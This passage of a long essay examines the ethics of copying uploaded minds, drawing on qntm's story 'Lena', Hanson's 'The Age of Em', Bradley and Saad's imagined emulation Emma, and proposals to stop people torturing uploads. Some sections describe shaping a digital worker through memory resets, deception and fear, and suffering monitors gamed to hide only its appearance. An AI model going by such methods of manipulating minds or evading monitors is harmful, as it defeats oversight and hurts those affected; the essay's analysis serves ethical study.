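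He also argues that small differences can't matter much. If an identical second life adds nothing, a second life in which one pixel of the visual field is briefly the wrong shade should add almost nothing. Strict Unification, by contrast, counts two experiences as separate if they differ at all. If Kent's discount applied to pain, instances that had only just diverged would still count for very little, and the total in the six-minute case would be lower than 900.1.

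Kent's example concerns good lives, however, and most of his reasons don't carry over to suffering. One version of futility is that identical runs share a single set of experiences, which is Unification again and would apply to pain as well as pleasure. His other reasons depend on what makes a good life worth adding. For instance, he thinks that a universe with a billion identical Alices would be less interesting, and less good to have created, than one with a billion different people. That may be a fair way to judge a collection of lives, but pain is bad for the instance that feels it, even if 999 others feel the same pain.

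Kent also suggests that giving Alice *N* lives is unfair when *N* people could have had one each. If fairness matters for suffering at all, it supports the opposite conclusion, because putting all the pain on one person seems worse than spreading it.

His remaining intuition is that he would be grateful for an extra year of life as an upload, but hardly more grateful for a promise to repeat that year in separate runs. The corresponding threat would be to repeat an hour of agony a thousand times. Someone about to become one of the instances might dread this no more than a single run, since each instance endures only one hour. But if a thousand strangers suffer for an hour, each of them also endures only one hour, and that is plainly worse than one stranger suffering for an hour. The discount on repeated runs therefore applies to pain only if Unification is true, and Bostrom's arguments against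 Unification are strong.

Similarity between two minds need not reduce the weight each should give the other's pain, and may even increase it. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) proposes that a mind in state *a* should weigh the welfare of a mind in state *b* roughly in proportion to 2 to the power −*K*(*b*|*a*), where *K*(*b*|*a*) is the length of the shortest program that can produce a description of *b* from a description of *a*. For two identical instances that program is very short, so each should give the other's pain close to the greatest possible weight. The proposal rests on speculative assumptions, and nobody can calculate *K* exactly.

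### Whose pain it is

Suppose the scan came from a woman who survived the procedure and is asleep at home during the hour, feeling nothing. Whether the holder is hurting her depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers have long studied through cases of duplication.

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) Kent discusses, imagined a machine that scans a man, destroys his body and builds two replicas elsewhere. Parfit held that the man would be neither replica, since he can't be identical to both. But each would have his memories and character, and Parfit thought this psychological continuity was what mattered in survival. He judged division to be about as good as ordinary survival, since having two successors is not the same as having none.

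Michael Cerullo's theory of psychological branching identity holds that a person's consciousness continues wherever there is continuity of psychological structure, so after a non-destructive scan it continues in both the original and the upload. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* defends this view against the more common one, that the old stream of consciousness stays in the brain while the upload starts a new one.

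Others question whether an upload would be the same person. Wang (2026) argues that if an upload is conscious, its consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me". In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater thinks a person could be uploaded only if a mind were an abstract object, which is an unusual view. One person could then have as many instances as a book has copies. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* uses a similar distinction, between a type and its tokens, to allow for branching. Even if the mind were abstract, the pain would occur in the running instances, just as a fire destroys printed copies of a novel but not the work itself.

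These theories differ on how the woman at home is related to her copies, but on all of them someone is harmed when a copy is hurt. On Cerullo's view, she herself continues in the thousand instances. On Parfit's, the instances are not her, but before the scan she had reason to care about their pain much as she would about her own future pain. On Wang's, each instance is a stranger who has her memories. A stranger can still validly object to being hurt, so a copy's complaint doesn't depend on its being the original.

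Kent warns that science may discover something new about identity. He compares this to fatherhood, which in some societies may once have meant little more than acting as a child's father. Genetics then revealed a further fact that many people came to care about. A similar discovery about uploads might settle whether an instance is the woman who was scanned, but it would not lessen the instance's pain during the hour.

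### Copying and the wrongs that can follow

An instance has a weaker complaint about being copied than about how its holder treats it, since without the copying it would not exist. A copied scan that nobody runs causes no suffering. But even if making a copy is harmless in itself, everything the holder then does with it still needs a justification.

A running copy has the wishes of the adult whose brain was scanned, and may want nothing to do with the person holding it. Forcing it to answer questions or keep that person company wrongs it even if it is comfortable. Whether the original could have agreed on its behalf is a separate dispute. Causing it pain is a further wrong, even if unintended, and a careless holder could do so by running a damaged scan.

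An instance also cannot leave its holder. Chomanski uses Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one person is vulnerable to another if they lack something they need to flourish, can get it only from that other person, and the other is free to withhold it. Chomanski adds that vulnerability is a matter of degree, and that it falls if there are more people to turn to, if the thing is less important, or if rules limit the other's freedom to refuse. An instance in private hands is at the extreme on all three counts, because it depends on one unsupervised holder for everything it perceives and for its continued existence. Unlike airline passengers, who also depend on someone else to keep them alive, it did not choose to be in this position.

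Chomanski tests whether such power is wrong in itself by imagining a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child for a man called Balthasar. The child will have a decent chance at life, but also an implant that lets Balthasar alone change the child's moods and intelligence, or kill the child. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, but clearly immoral in a world of selfish people who often enjoy others' suffering. The difference is the likelihood of abuse, which depends partly on whether anything restrains the person with the power, and secrecy removes most of those restraints.

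Resetting an upload against its will is a wrong that no captor can commit against a human. Sandberg told Live Science that uploads could have "partial deaths", in which one is destroyed and then restored from a backup without its most recent memories. He thought these might not seem as bad as ordinary death. That may be right for an upload that chooses to take a risk, but a forced reset destroys part of the upload's life and erases its knowledge of what its holder did. Losing the memory does not undo the pain, just as a patient who wakes during surgery has still suffered even if a drug later erases the memory.

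Permanent deletion is more disputed. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, opposes irreversibly destroying knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner, and thinks doing so is worse the harder they are to replace. He would therefore treat deleting the last copy of an upload as murder. If other copies exist, someone can restore the deleted one from backup, and the deletion seems to him "at worst like property damage". Exolymph (2016) replies that killing five of several identical copies would be wrong because each is a self-aware mind.

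Aaronson's principle has stricter consequences than his remark about property suggests. If an instance has run for a week since its last backup, deleting it destroys a week of thoughts and memories that exist nowhere else. The principle also doesn't address pain. Aaronson designed it to work without deciding whether uploads are conscious, so it doesn't distinguish a holder who deletes a contented instance from one who tortures the instance first. Deleting an instance may even be kind if nothing else can relieve its pain.

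The last of these wrongs is to the original's privacy and good name. A holder could question an instance about her marriage or her money, and an instance that believed it was in safe hands might well answer. He could also publish its words as hers. If she never discovered the theft, she would not learn how a stranger knew so much about her. These harms would remain even if Jaeger were right and none of the thousand instances felt anything.

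## Copies kept for work: the story "Lena" and Hanson's "The Age of Em"

The writer qntm published the short story "Lena" on his own website in 2021. It is written as an encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, a computer file holding a brain scan of Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate. In the story, this is the first scan of a human brain that runs without crashing. The article describes the file's size, its temperament and the jobs it does well. The file's holders use copies of Acevedo to get work done for the price of running the computer, and they bear him no ill will.

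The title "Lena" refers to Lena Forsén, whose photograph from a 1972 issue of *Playboy* became a standard test picture for image-processing software. A participant in *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, points out that engineers used the picture without her consent and later against her explicit wishes.

### How Acevedo loses control of his scan

Researchers at the University of New Mexico scan Acevedo in August 2031. The procedure leaves him alive and well, and at first he controls who receives copies. Between 2031 and 2049 other research organisations receive more than eighty, and Acevedo, or later a body he founds to manage the rights, approves each one.

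In 2049 it emerges that many people are sharing the scan and experimenting on it without Acevedo's permission. His attempts to stop them make matters worse, because a series of American court decisions find that he has no right to control how others use the scan, much as real courts have ruled against patients over tissue from their own bodies. Unauthorised holders, who until then had some reason to hide, can now copy MMAcevedo openly, and it becomes the most widely distributed human scan in the world.

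The story leaves out who leaked the file, but with eighty authorised copies, a leak is likely even if every archive is careful. If each archive had a one percent chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 55 percent. Better compression also shrinks the file from about an exabyte to a few terabytes, and versions without most of Acevedo's memories are smaller still. These sizes are invented, but they show how a scan that is at first too large to copy easily could become easy to copy while the person scanned is still alive.

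Late in his life, when holders of uploads can run millions of them at a hundred times normal speed, Acevedo calls being uploaded the greatest mistake he ever made and wants every copy deleted. He dies in 2073. By the time of the article, his instances have together lived through more than 152 billion subjective years, and several million are running at any moment.

### How the holders make the instances work

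Most uploads in the story wake up disoriented and soon panic, because their originals had heard what happens to uploads. Before such an upload can do work, its holder has to run it at high speed through a "cooperation protocol". qntm gives parts of these protocols bland names, such as "red-washing" and "blue-washing", and never explains what they involve.

Because Acevedo was scanned before people understood the hazards, each instance wakes up cheerful and curious, guesses that it is about to take part in a planned experiment, and asks how the original Acevedo is. This ignorance makes the file valuable. The instances need no coercion, so on suitable tasks they spend over 99 percent of their running time working.

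The holders preserve that ignorance by lying. They have learned through years of trial and error that an instance works best if it believes the date is in the second quarter of 2033. An earlier date makes it suspicious because its virtual surroundings are too good for the period, and a much later one leads to awkward questions about the world. Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, compares the technique to prompt engineering, which means wording a request so that a chatbot does what its user wants. If a task requires the true year, the holders supply a mostly fictional history and claim that the original is enjoying his retirement, because news of his death makes the instance withdraw.

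No instance begins with what earlier ones learned about these lies, because each starts from the same moment in August 2031. The holders have decades of records on how Acevedo responds to each lie, while the instance is hearing them all for the first time. If it works out the truth after a few hundred hours, the holder can delete it and start another that is as trusting as the first was at the start. Even enslaved people could warn newcomers about an overseer, but an instance can warn others only if its holder lets them meet.

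The same ignorance of events after 2031 eventually makes MMAcevedo a poor worker. As Mercator recounts, its performance declines from the early 2060s, and by 2075 its English and Spanish are old-fashioned. Employers come to regard it as obsolete but still use it for all kinds of work, because it is free and its behavior is well known.

Richard Ngo has since written a sequel to the story, and readers have argued at length about the technology in it. qntm replied in January 2022 with an essay, "'Lena' isn't about uploading". He wrote that the story is about appetites people already have, and that whether an upload is human or deserves rights is beside the point. The story shows a business ideal in which "all of the humanity of your workforce is abstracted away behind an API", an API being the set of commands through which one program uses another. His real-world example was the gig economy,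 where Uber's drivers follow instructions from an algorithm. The comparison is fair as satire, but Uber's drivers, unlike the upload in the story, can stop working if they hate the job.

"Lena" is a parable, so it is no evidence that uploads will be treated this way. Some of its details don't even make business sense. A holder who has talked an upload into cooperating could save it in that state and start every later instance from there, without repeating the protocol. In the story, people have also trained instances of Acevedo in other languages, but the training takes subjective years and leaves them too exhausted or rebellious to be very useful. If that were generally true, nobody could build an industry on trained copies. But the economist Robin Hanson expects such copies to take over the whole economy.

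### One trained worker, many copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson uses ordinary economics and social science to try to work out what would happen if brain emulation arrived before other software could match human workers. He calls an upload an "em". He assumes that engineers can run a brain but don't understand it well enough to make more than a few limited tweaks. An employer who wants a better worker therefore has to find a talented person, train one em of that person, and copy the trained em.

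A small example shows what this does to wages. Assume that an instance costs 10,000 dollars in hardware, energy and cooling for each subjective year, that training one as an accountant costs a million dollars in all, and that each trained copy works for 20 subjective years. If the firm makes *N* copies, each year of an accountant's work costs

10,000 + 1,000,000 / (20 × *N*) dollars.

| Copies | Training cost per year of work | Total cost per year of work |
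|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| 10 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 1,000 | $50 | $10,050 |
| 100,000 | $0.50 | $10,000.50 |

If clients pay 30,000 dollars a year for an accountant, the firm makes nearly 20,000 on each additional copy, so it runs more copies. Rivals with their own trained accountants do the same, and the price falls until it barely covers the hardware. Almost no profit is then left, so it makes little difference whether the firm or the em receives it.

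Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that the number of ems grows until wages are near subsistence, where most human wages have been throughout history. For an em, subsistence means the cost of staying switched on. He estimates that the em economy could double roughly every month, compared with every 15 years today, because employers would no longer have to wait for workers to grow up. Running ems faster hardly changes their wage per subjective year, because the hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to the speed.

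Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* adds that Hanson expects employers to copy ems at their most productive age, subjectively around 50, and to copy successful teams whole. Copying a team would also preserve working relationships that took years to form, including friendships and quarrels, and an employer could start the same team a thousand times.

Hanson is less sure of his predictions than their detail suggests. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes his estimates that the analysis will usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent unconditionally. Given those estimates, the reviewer found it odd that the book has two pages on how people might swear. Hanson's prediction about wages is among the more secure, since it assumes little more than cheap copying and many competing sellers. But if one company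 held the only good scan of an accountant, it could keep the price far above the cost of hardware.

### Copies made for one task

Because copying is cheap, workers can also be temporary. A busy em can make a copy, which Hanson calls a "spur", to do one job and report the result. The spur then ends, or retires to a slower life that costs little to run. In his scenario, most ems are spurs. Hanson has compared ending a spur to forgetting a party, since the em who made the copy carries on and lacks only the memory of the spur's few hours.

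Comparing a spur's ending to a lapse of memory is reasonable for an em that makes spurs of itself and accepts that it might wake up as one. But the spur lives through its own few hours, and by the end it may want more time. The comparison becomes less accurate as the spur diverges from the em it was copied from.

Under the assumptions above, an hour of subjective time costs 1.14 dollars. An accountant who works eight hours in every 24 costs 3.42 dollars for each hour worked, because the employer also pays for sleep and leisure. A spur that starts rested and ends before it tires works every hour it exists, so it costs a third as much. Employers would therefore have a financial incentive to use short-lived copies even if they had nothing against their workers.

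Retiring a spur is cheap, but often costs more than the job it was made for. A four-hour task uses 4.57 dollars of hardware. Keeping the spur running afterwards at a thousandth of normal speed costs 10 dollars a year, which exceeds the cost of the task within six months. At that speed, the spur would live through less than nine subjective hours a year. An em who insists on retirement for its spurs would have to compete with ems who don't.

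### Stolen and freely shared ems

Theft is important in the economy Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*. Some ems let anyone copy and run them, but most fear "mind-theft", which could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments.

The last item gives other people a financial reason to prevent theft. In the example, a firm that spent a million dollars training its accountant needs to charge 10,050 dollars a year for each of a thousand copies to recover the money. A thief who copies the trained scan has no training expense and can charge 10,000. The firm and the accountant's other copies have a strong interest in finding him, and he can't stay completely hidden because he needs customers. Acevedo gets no such help in "Lena", because after the court rulings nobody would lose money if someone copied him again. This protection is also weaker when someone runs a stolen accountant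 only to do his own books, since he has no customers who could expose him.

If ems allow anyone to run them, nobody needs to steal a copy. They might do this out of generosity, or because they want as many copies as possible. Either way, they can't choose who starts the next instance. MMAcevedo's popularity after it becomes obsolete is consistent with this, since a mediocre worker with no licence fee may be a better bargain than a good one with a high fee.

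### Willing workers or slaves

Hanson expects most ems to work willingly. Since one person can be copied into millions of workers, employers need only a few people who are good at a job and don't mind the life that comes with it. The trained copies in "Lena" are useless because Acevedo never chose the training and has no life apart from it, so they are little evidence of how an em who wanted the job would turn out.

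Bryan Caplan, an economist at the same university, thought this much too optimistic. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), he asked why the people who create ems wouldn't motivate them with pain or the threat of death. Hanson replied that he had been careful not to rule out slavery, but saw no good reason to expect that most ems would be slaves. He argued that most people in history have not been slaves, even where competition was strong, and that slaves who worked under torture were not known for high output. *The Future of Slavery*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, puts the share of slaves at about 10 percent in both the Roman Empire and the American South, and about 0.3 percent in the world today.

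Caplan answered on his blog, Bet On It, that copying removes a major obstacle to running slaves efficiently. An owner usually doesn't know how much a worker could do if he tried. With ems, the owner can start a few dozen copies, give them "life-or-death incentives to excel", and measure what they achieve. He then knows what to demand from every other copy. Overcoming Bias' *Oarsman Pay Parable* quotes Caplan's example of what happens without that knowledge. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90 percent of his slaves. If all the workers are copies with the same known ability, he can set a quota that each can only just meet, and will seldom have to carry out the threat.

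Hanson and Caplan never agreed. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan called the Soviet Union's nuclear scientists a "powerful" example of skilled work under coercion, though he granted that Soviet and Nazi slaves normally produced little. He also dismissed the research on motivating workers because little of it explicitly includes slaves. Hanson thought that docile people were not especially productive and that the research was still the best guide available.

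An employer in an open market has little reason to enslave copies, and Hanson's own model supports this better than the history of slavery does. When a thousand willing copies compete, an accountant costs 10,050 dollars a year. A captive still needs 10,000 dollars of hardware, so enslaving one would save the employer only 50 dollars a year and leave him with a worker who hated him.

His argument from history is weaker, because the low share of slaves in past economies partly reflects costs that a holder of uploads would not have to pay. *The Future of Slavery* lists the costs that decide whether slavery pays, including restraint, escape, rebellion, sabotage, monitoring, and the effect of pain on a worker's concentration. Restraining an upload on a computer with no network connection costs nothing, the upload has nowhere to escape to, and the holder can end a rebellion by stopping the program.

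Sabotage is harder to rule out. A captive who writes software can leave a subtle flaw in it. The holder might give the same task to several instances and compare the results, but instances of one scan may well think of the same trick, so he needs an independent way to check the work. Fear therefore works poorly for research or design, where a bad result can look good for years, and better for jobs such as transcribing a recording, where he can quickly spot mistakes.

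Resets remove another practical reason to avoid cruelty. Long abuse makes a human worker ill or bitter, and both reduce output, but resetting a copy every morning prevents either. In "Lena", an instance develops serious mental illness within a year or two of heavy work. That would give the employer of an ordinary worker a good reason to ease the load, but a holder who can return to the original scan at any time only has to reset the instance before it breaks down.

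Captives are also more useful for work that a willing em would refuse. A free accountant hired to help with a fraud might go to the police, but a stolen one with the same skill could not. Hanson's picture is therefore more convincing for open markets with many willing suppliers, and Caplan's for a holder who works in secret. Most of the reasons to treat a worker tolerably are that the worker could otherwise leave, slow down or tell somebody, and a copy in private hands can do very little of that.

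### When the upload is the product

An upload may also earn money for its holder without doing a job. Amazon's comedy series *Upload*, which began in 2020, is set at a company, Horizen, that scans dying people and runs them in a virtual resort. Its customers are living people. João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin examine the show's legal side in JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021). Nathan, the main character, accepts the terms of service on a hospital gurney, and afterwards his girlfriend controls the account and decides what he wears, eats and buys. If an account holder stops paying, Horizen can slow or delete the upload.

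In the series, the law does not recognise uploads as persons. They can't work for pay, own property or make contracts, and Horizen owns whatever they create. Marinotti and Lubin compare this with a 2020 decision in which a Chinese court gave Tencent the rights to stories written by Dreamwriter, a program the company had built. They conclude that Horizen sells its uploads to their relatives as a product, and can also profit from the uploads' labour.

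They think Californian courts would uphold Nathan's agreement under current law. To strike down a take-it-or-leave-it contract, a court there must find the terms themselves overly harsh or one-sided, in addition to any unfairness in how the parties came to sign. If the court doesn't regard the upload as a person, it won't see harsh treatment of the upload as harm to anyone. The main premise of this argument, that the upload isn't a person, comes from the series. A real court could also consider the bargain from the point of view of the living man, who gave up all his future rights while he was dying, and might well find it harsh enough to strike down.

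Relatives are probably better holders than strangers, since most of them want the upload to be happy. But they are paying for its company, and if its existence depends on their monthly fee, it has good reason to seem cheerful. The protesters in the series don't notice this problem. They are angry that only the rich can afford to be uploaded, and they campaign for everyone's right to be uploaded rather than for the rights of people who already have been.

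Also unlike in "Lena", nobody has lost control of a scan. Everything is signed for and follows the company's own rules, but Nathan is still at the mercy of whoever pays, so preventing the theft of scans would not help him.

### Lives much better or much worse than ours

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2021 that the same control over an upload's surroundings could make its life far better than any human life so far. He uses the term "digital people" for uploads and other conscious minds like ours that run as software. They would never have to go hungry or fall ill. A virtual world could make violence impossible if its software never sent one person the signals that correspond to a punch from another. Digital people could also copy themselves to try a different career or way of life, then compare the results.

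In the bad case Karnofsky describes, whoever owns a server may run whatever they like on it. People might then experiment on copies of themselves, force them to work, or release them for anyone to use and abuse. He thinks a world of digital people would need effective protection for basic human rights from the start, because early choices could become permanent. For example, software could return a whole community to an earlier state whenever someone threatened the ruler, or it could stop anyone from becoming a dictator.

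He admires Hanson's book for showing how radical the technology could be, but finds it too specific in many places and doesn't expect a real world of digital people to resemble it much. His own claims are more modest and easier to accept, since they depend mostly on who controls the computer. For the same reason, his safeguards are limited, because a virtual world that makes violence impossible protects only the people inside it. A thief who copies a scan out of that world can run it in another one and set the rules there.

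### Workers who have been made willing

The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that companies could mass-produce emulations as cheap labour soon after creating the first usable one. Developing an emulation takes vastly more computing than running it, so a company would profit by selling its services on a large scale. An emulation released as open-source software would spread without a seller. Their main subject is alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that agree with human values, and they illustrate what it could involve with an imagined emulation called Emma.

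A company builds Emma in 2080 from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not an upload of any one person. It then changes her by trial and error. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts the numbers that define her mind and tests her again. It also deceives her about where she is. It makes her feel fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having such thoughts. One stage lasts about ten million subjective years, or just under two years in real time.

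The company also looks for the state in which Emma works best. For many office tasks, she is most productive when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. Running her while she sleeps would waste money, so the company keeps returning her to productive states. For research, it assigns parts of a problem to copies that last only long enough to report an answer. Emma's belief about the holiday closely resembles Acevedo's false date in 2033, and the resets follow the same reasoning as the accountant's hourly cost.

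Emma would say that she is happy to do people's taxes for nothing. Bradley and Saad hold that she is still exploited, because the company produced her enthusiasm through suffering and deception, and she never freely agreed to the work. Their argument also bears on Hanson's willing workers. An em who liked accounting before the scan and knew what copying meant has given some sort of consent. If a company edited the dislike out of her, her willingness shows only that the editing worked. Hanson largely avoids this problem by assuming that nobody can usefully redesign an em, but Emma's makers don't need to understand how her mind works. They make random changes and keep the ones that help, a process that takes a long subjective time but little real time.

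It would be hard to tell the two kinds of worker apart, because both would turn up rested and glad to begin. To tell them apart, a buyer would need to see the record of how the company had made its worker, and the company would have strong reasons to keep that record private.

Bradley and Saad use Emma's story to illustrate wrongs that could occur, and they don't claim that a typical emulation would suffer all of them. They count her sale as a further wrong. The company can foresee that some instances will go to armies, totalitarian governments, and private buyers who are sadistic or don't care how she feels. An indifferent buyer might still treat her decently to get more work out of her, but a sadist wouldn't have that incentive because he wouldn't need her to work.

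## Copies kept for cruelty: the debate on preventing torture of uploads

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides risks of very large-scale suffering by their cause. Incidental risks are side effects of pursuing some other goal, agential risks come from beings who intend the harm, and natural risks involve no agent. Acevedo's employers in "Lena" cause suffering incidentally and would presumably stop if they found a cheaper way to get the work done, whereas a torturer, who intends the suffering, would not.

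People who take uploading seriously have argued online about whether anyone could prevent the torture of uploads. The person who started the discussion pointed to video games, where some players go to great trouble to make other players miserable, apparently for its own sake, and some enjoy tormenting the characters in *The Sims*, a game about running a household. This person thought tormenting a Sim had no moral importance, but took it as a sign of what people like to do. If uploading were easy, the person argued, copying would be too, and it would be hard to imagine security good enough to keep every copy away from such people.

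Others doubted the evidence from games. Players may torment a Sim because they know that nobody suffers, just as they shoot zombies, and some only want to see what the game allows. On this view, people mainly need to learn that uploads, unlike Sims, can suffer. But many people abuse animals, children and spouses despite knowing that they are conscious, and others may hold back only because they fear the consequences.

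Caplan predicted on Econlib (2016) that people would treat uploads worse than they treat other mammals, "closer to the way we treat videogame characters". He cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change as soon as someone who looks human turns out to be a machine. These episodes are evidence only of what scriptwriters found believable, and people who had known the original person might well react differently.

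### What the holder wants

A holder's motive determines whose scan he needs and whether he can keep it secret. A sadist can use any mind that suffers, so even if most people guard their scans well, he can take a poorly guarded one or use one that its owner gave away, and he needn't tell anyone. Richard Ngo's story "Masterpiece" (2024), the sequel to "Lena", imagines a holder who might do similar damage without wishing to hurt anybody. It is written as an announcement for a competition in which entrants alter copies of Acevedo's mind as works of art.

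Someone seeking revenge needs a scan of one particular person, so the most likely thief is someone close to her, such as a partner who takes a copy when leaving after a quarrel. Security against strangers won't stop a partner who knows the password. But if she discovered the theft, she would have a good idea of whom to suspect, and the thief may want her to discover it.

A blackmailer threatens to hurt copies of the original unless she pays. He has to contact her, so she learns of the theft and the police have a message to trace. He must also show that he has the scan, which he can do by getting an instance to reveal something that only she would know. But he can't prove that he has deleted every copy, so she gains very little by paying. If people understood this and refused to pay, blackmail would be less attractive, although a blackmailer might still carry out one threat to frighten his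 next victim.

Interrogation is different because the holder wants information, such as a password or the whereabouts of a relative. If one approach fails, he resets the instance so that it doesn't remember the attempt, then tries another. If each approach independently has a 2 percent chance of working, he has a 98 percent chance of succeeding within 200 attempts. He can check a password at once, but an account of past events is harder to verify, and someone in pain may say anything that might make it stop.

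An interrogator may get more from a copy without cruelty. In "White Christmas", a 2014 episode of the TV series *Black Mirror*, a copy of a murderer called Joe believes that he has spent five years in a remote cabin with a man named Matt. Over Christmas Day, Matt draws a confession out of the copy by telling stories of his own, and the police will use it to convict the real Joe. The cruelty comes after the confession, when an officer sets the copy to live through a thousand years a minute in the cabin, with one Christmas song on repeat. The officer gains no information from this, and the real Joe feels none of it.

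### How much one holder could do

A captor with one human victim can cause at most one day of suffering per day. A hundred copies of an upload running at 1,000 times normal speed would together live through 100,000 subjective days, or about 274 years, in one day.

Each assumption behind this figure could be false. If software can't feel, the total is zero. If exact duplicates share one experience and the hundred instances never differ, the total is 1,000 days, or 2.7 years. Nobody knows whether hardware could run a brain a thousand times faster than a living one, because the simulated cells would have to exchange signals a thousand times faster too, and messages between processors take time. At normal speed, the hundred instances would live through only 100 days in total.

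Electricity is a further limit. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Today's computers could not emulate one on anything like so little power, but suppose that engineers one day match it. A holder could then produce the same 274 years in several ways:

| Instances | Speed | Clock time | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 times normal | 1 day | 2 megawatts |
| 100 | 10 times normal | 100 days | 20 kilowatts |
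| 100 | Normal | 2.7 years | 2 kilowatts |
| 1 | Normal | 274 years | 20 watts |

Every row uses 48,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about 7,000 dollars at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A patient holder can therefore reach the same total without running the copies at high speed. The one-day run needs as much power as a small data centre, and somebody would probably notice, but the slow run with a hundred instances needs only two kilowatts, about as much as an electric heater. If the computers were a thousand times less efficient than the brain, the slow run would need two megawatts, which few private individuals could manage. The copy of Joe would then need more than ten gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

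These calculations weaken an otherwise sensible reply, that uploading would make torture easier without making the problem overwhelming. The internet made pornography easier to get, and people consumed more of it. Torture might grow similarly, but most people don't want to torture anyone, however easy it is, so the number of torturers might rise only modestly. The reply may be right about the number of torturers, but it leaves out how much suffering each could cause. If torturers became ten times as common and each caused a thousand times as much suffering, the total would be ten thousand times larger.

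### Proposed defences

The most complete defence would require one central authority's permission to run any program. Supporters usually imagine a superintelligent AI as the authority, acting as a kind of operating system for the solar system. This would stop private torture if it worked. But whoever controlled or corrupted the authority would have complete power over every upload, and nobody could appeal to an outside power. It also would not protect people scanned before it exists.

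A more modest answer is to rely on ordinary criminal law. One participant compared the problem to online gambling, which a state could end by banning computers. If the state wants to keep the internet, it has to accept a persistent underworld, along with regular arrests and court cases. Most societies tolerate this for gambling, but whether they could tolerate it for torture depends on how many cases the police would miss. Uploads would be harder to protect than human victims, because kidnapping a person is inconvenient and risky, whereas a file is easy to take and hide. Someone in a related exchange observed that millions of people who would never kidnap an orchestra download its music illegally.

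One technical defence would be to build uploads that nobody can copy, perhaps by tying each one to specific hardware. The upload would then have no backup, and someone could still steal the machine. Another suggestion was to give the upload control over its own experience, so that a hostile holder could delete it but not coerce it. That would take a much better understanding of the brain than running an emulation does, and the designers would have to hide the defence in the code well enough that the holder couldn't find and remove it. A more developed idea is to use encryption to hide the mind from the computer's owner. These measures protect only the minds that have them, so a sadist could look for an older scan without them, or perhaps generate a new mind from a recipe.

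The remaining suggestion was to change human nature. A society able to upload minds could probably also alter them, and people might choose to become kinder because kind people cooperate better. But sadists who enjoy their sadism would be unlikely to volunteer, and ordinary people might refuse for fear of becoming easy prey for those still capable of violence. Even if the treatment made the average person much gentler, a few people holding copies might remain unchanged, and they could do great harm.

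### Surprise inspections

One participant proposed an association with four rules. Members deal only with other members. They submit to random surprise inspections of their computers, and the association expels anyone who mistreats emulations. Anyone willing to follow the rules may join. The association tries to keep outsiders from having emulation technology, by force if necessary.

The person who started the discussion replied that this would achieve little without a broad consensus against torturing ems. Members would have to value each other's company more than that of everyone outside, and the association would have to win its fights. Another participant imagined the same rules for homes, with surprise visits to check whether people were mistreating their children, spouses, elderly relatives or pets, but he didn't expect anyone to found such an association soon.

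One reply was that such a system already exists and is called government, except that people have to opt out rather than in. The comparison fails because police in most countries need a reason to suspect abuse before they enter a home, whereas these inspectors could come on any day without one. Requiring a reason works tolerably well for children because neighbours hear things and teachers notice bruises. An instance has no neighbours or teachers, so the police would seldom have grounds to search. To find such victims, a state would have to search people it did not suspect or rely on luck.

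Even random searches might fail. If a holder runs a hundred copies on only one day of the year, an inspector who comes once a year on a random day has a 1 in 365 chance of catching them running. Looking for the stored scan would work better, but he could keep it on a drive in somebody else's house. If she found a file she couldn't interpret, the surest way to learn whether it contained a mind in agony might be to run it, which would continue any suffering.

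An inspector would need to tell torture from other things people do with software. Some uploads might choose frightening or painful simulations, as people now choose horror films and marathons, and the inspector would have to verify that they had agreed. A holder who controls everything an instance perceives could coach it to say it had agreed.

Detectors built into the hardware could replace some inspections if scientists knew how to recognise suffering. *Digital Suffering* (Saad, 2023) introduces a strategy that Saad and Bradley call Access Monitor Prevent, which aims to find out what digital minds experience and use that knowledge to prevent their suffering. Bradley and Saad later describe how this could go wrong for Emma, a digital mind. Her makers might block any state known to correspond to pain in humans, but training would push her into states that neuroscientists could not yet interpret.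 The company would also have an incentive to prevent only the appearance of suffering.

An unaltered upload should be easier to monitor than an altered one, since its states would mostly stay within the human range. A hostile holder is harder to deal with than a careless company, because he would try to disable the detector or buy a computer made before detectors became compulsory.

### The comparison with illegal images

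*Digital minds must be protected from torture*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises much the same worry on economic grounds. Its author expects AI to bring explosive growth and far more computing hardware, much of it in private hands. Some programs run on that hardware, including uploads of humans or animals, may have moral status. Some owners would abuse them, and the author notes that people already write online about enjoying putting characters generated by language models through gory or distressing scenes. The author does not claim that this is wrong today, but fears that torturing a mind could become as easy as the internet made sharing images of child abuse.

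The comparison is apt in that both crimes involve files that people can copy without limit and keep at home, and the victim cannot report the holder. But people who collect illegal images usually get them from others, which gives the police networks to infiltrate. A torturer needs to obtain a scan only once, and can then produce new suffering for years without contacting anyone. Online services also find known images by comparing files with a list. They could look for a known stolen scan in the same way, but this would fail if the thief encrypted the file or never sent it anywhere.

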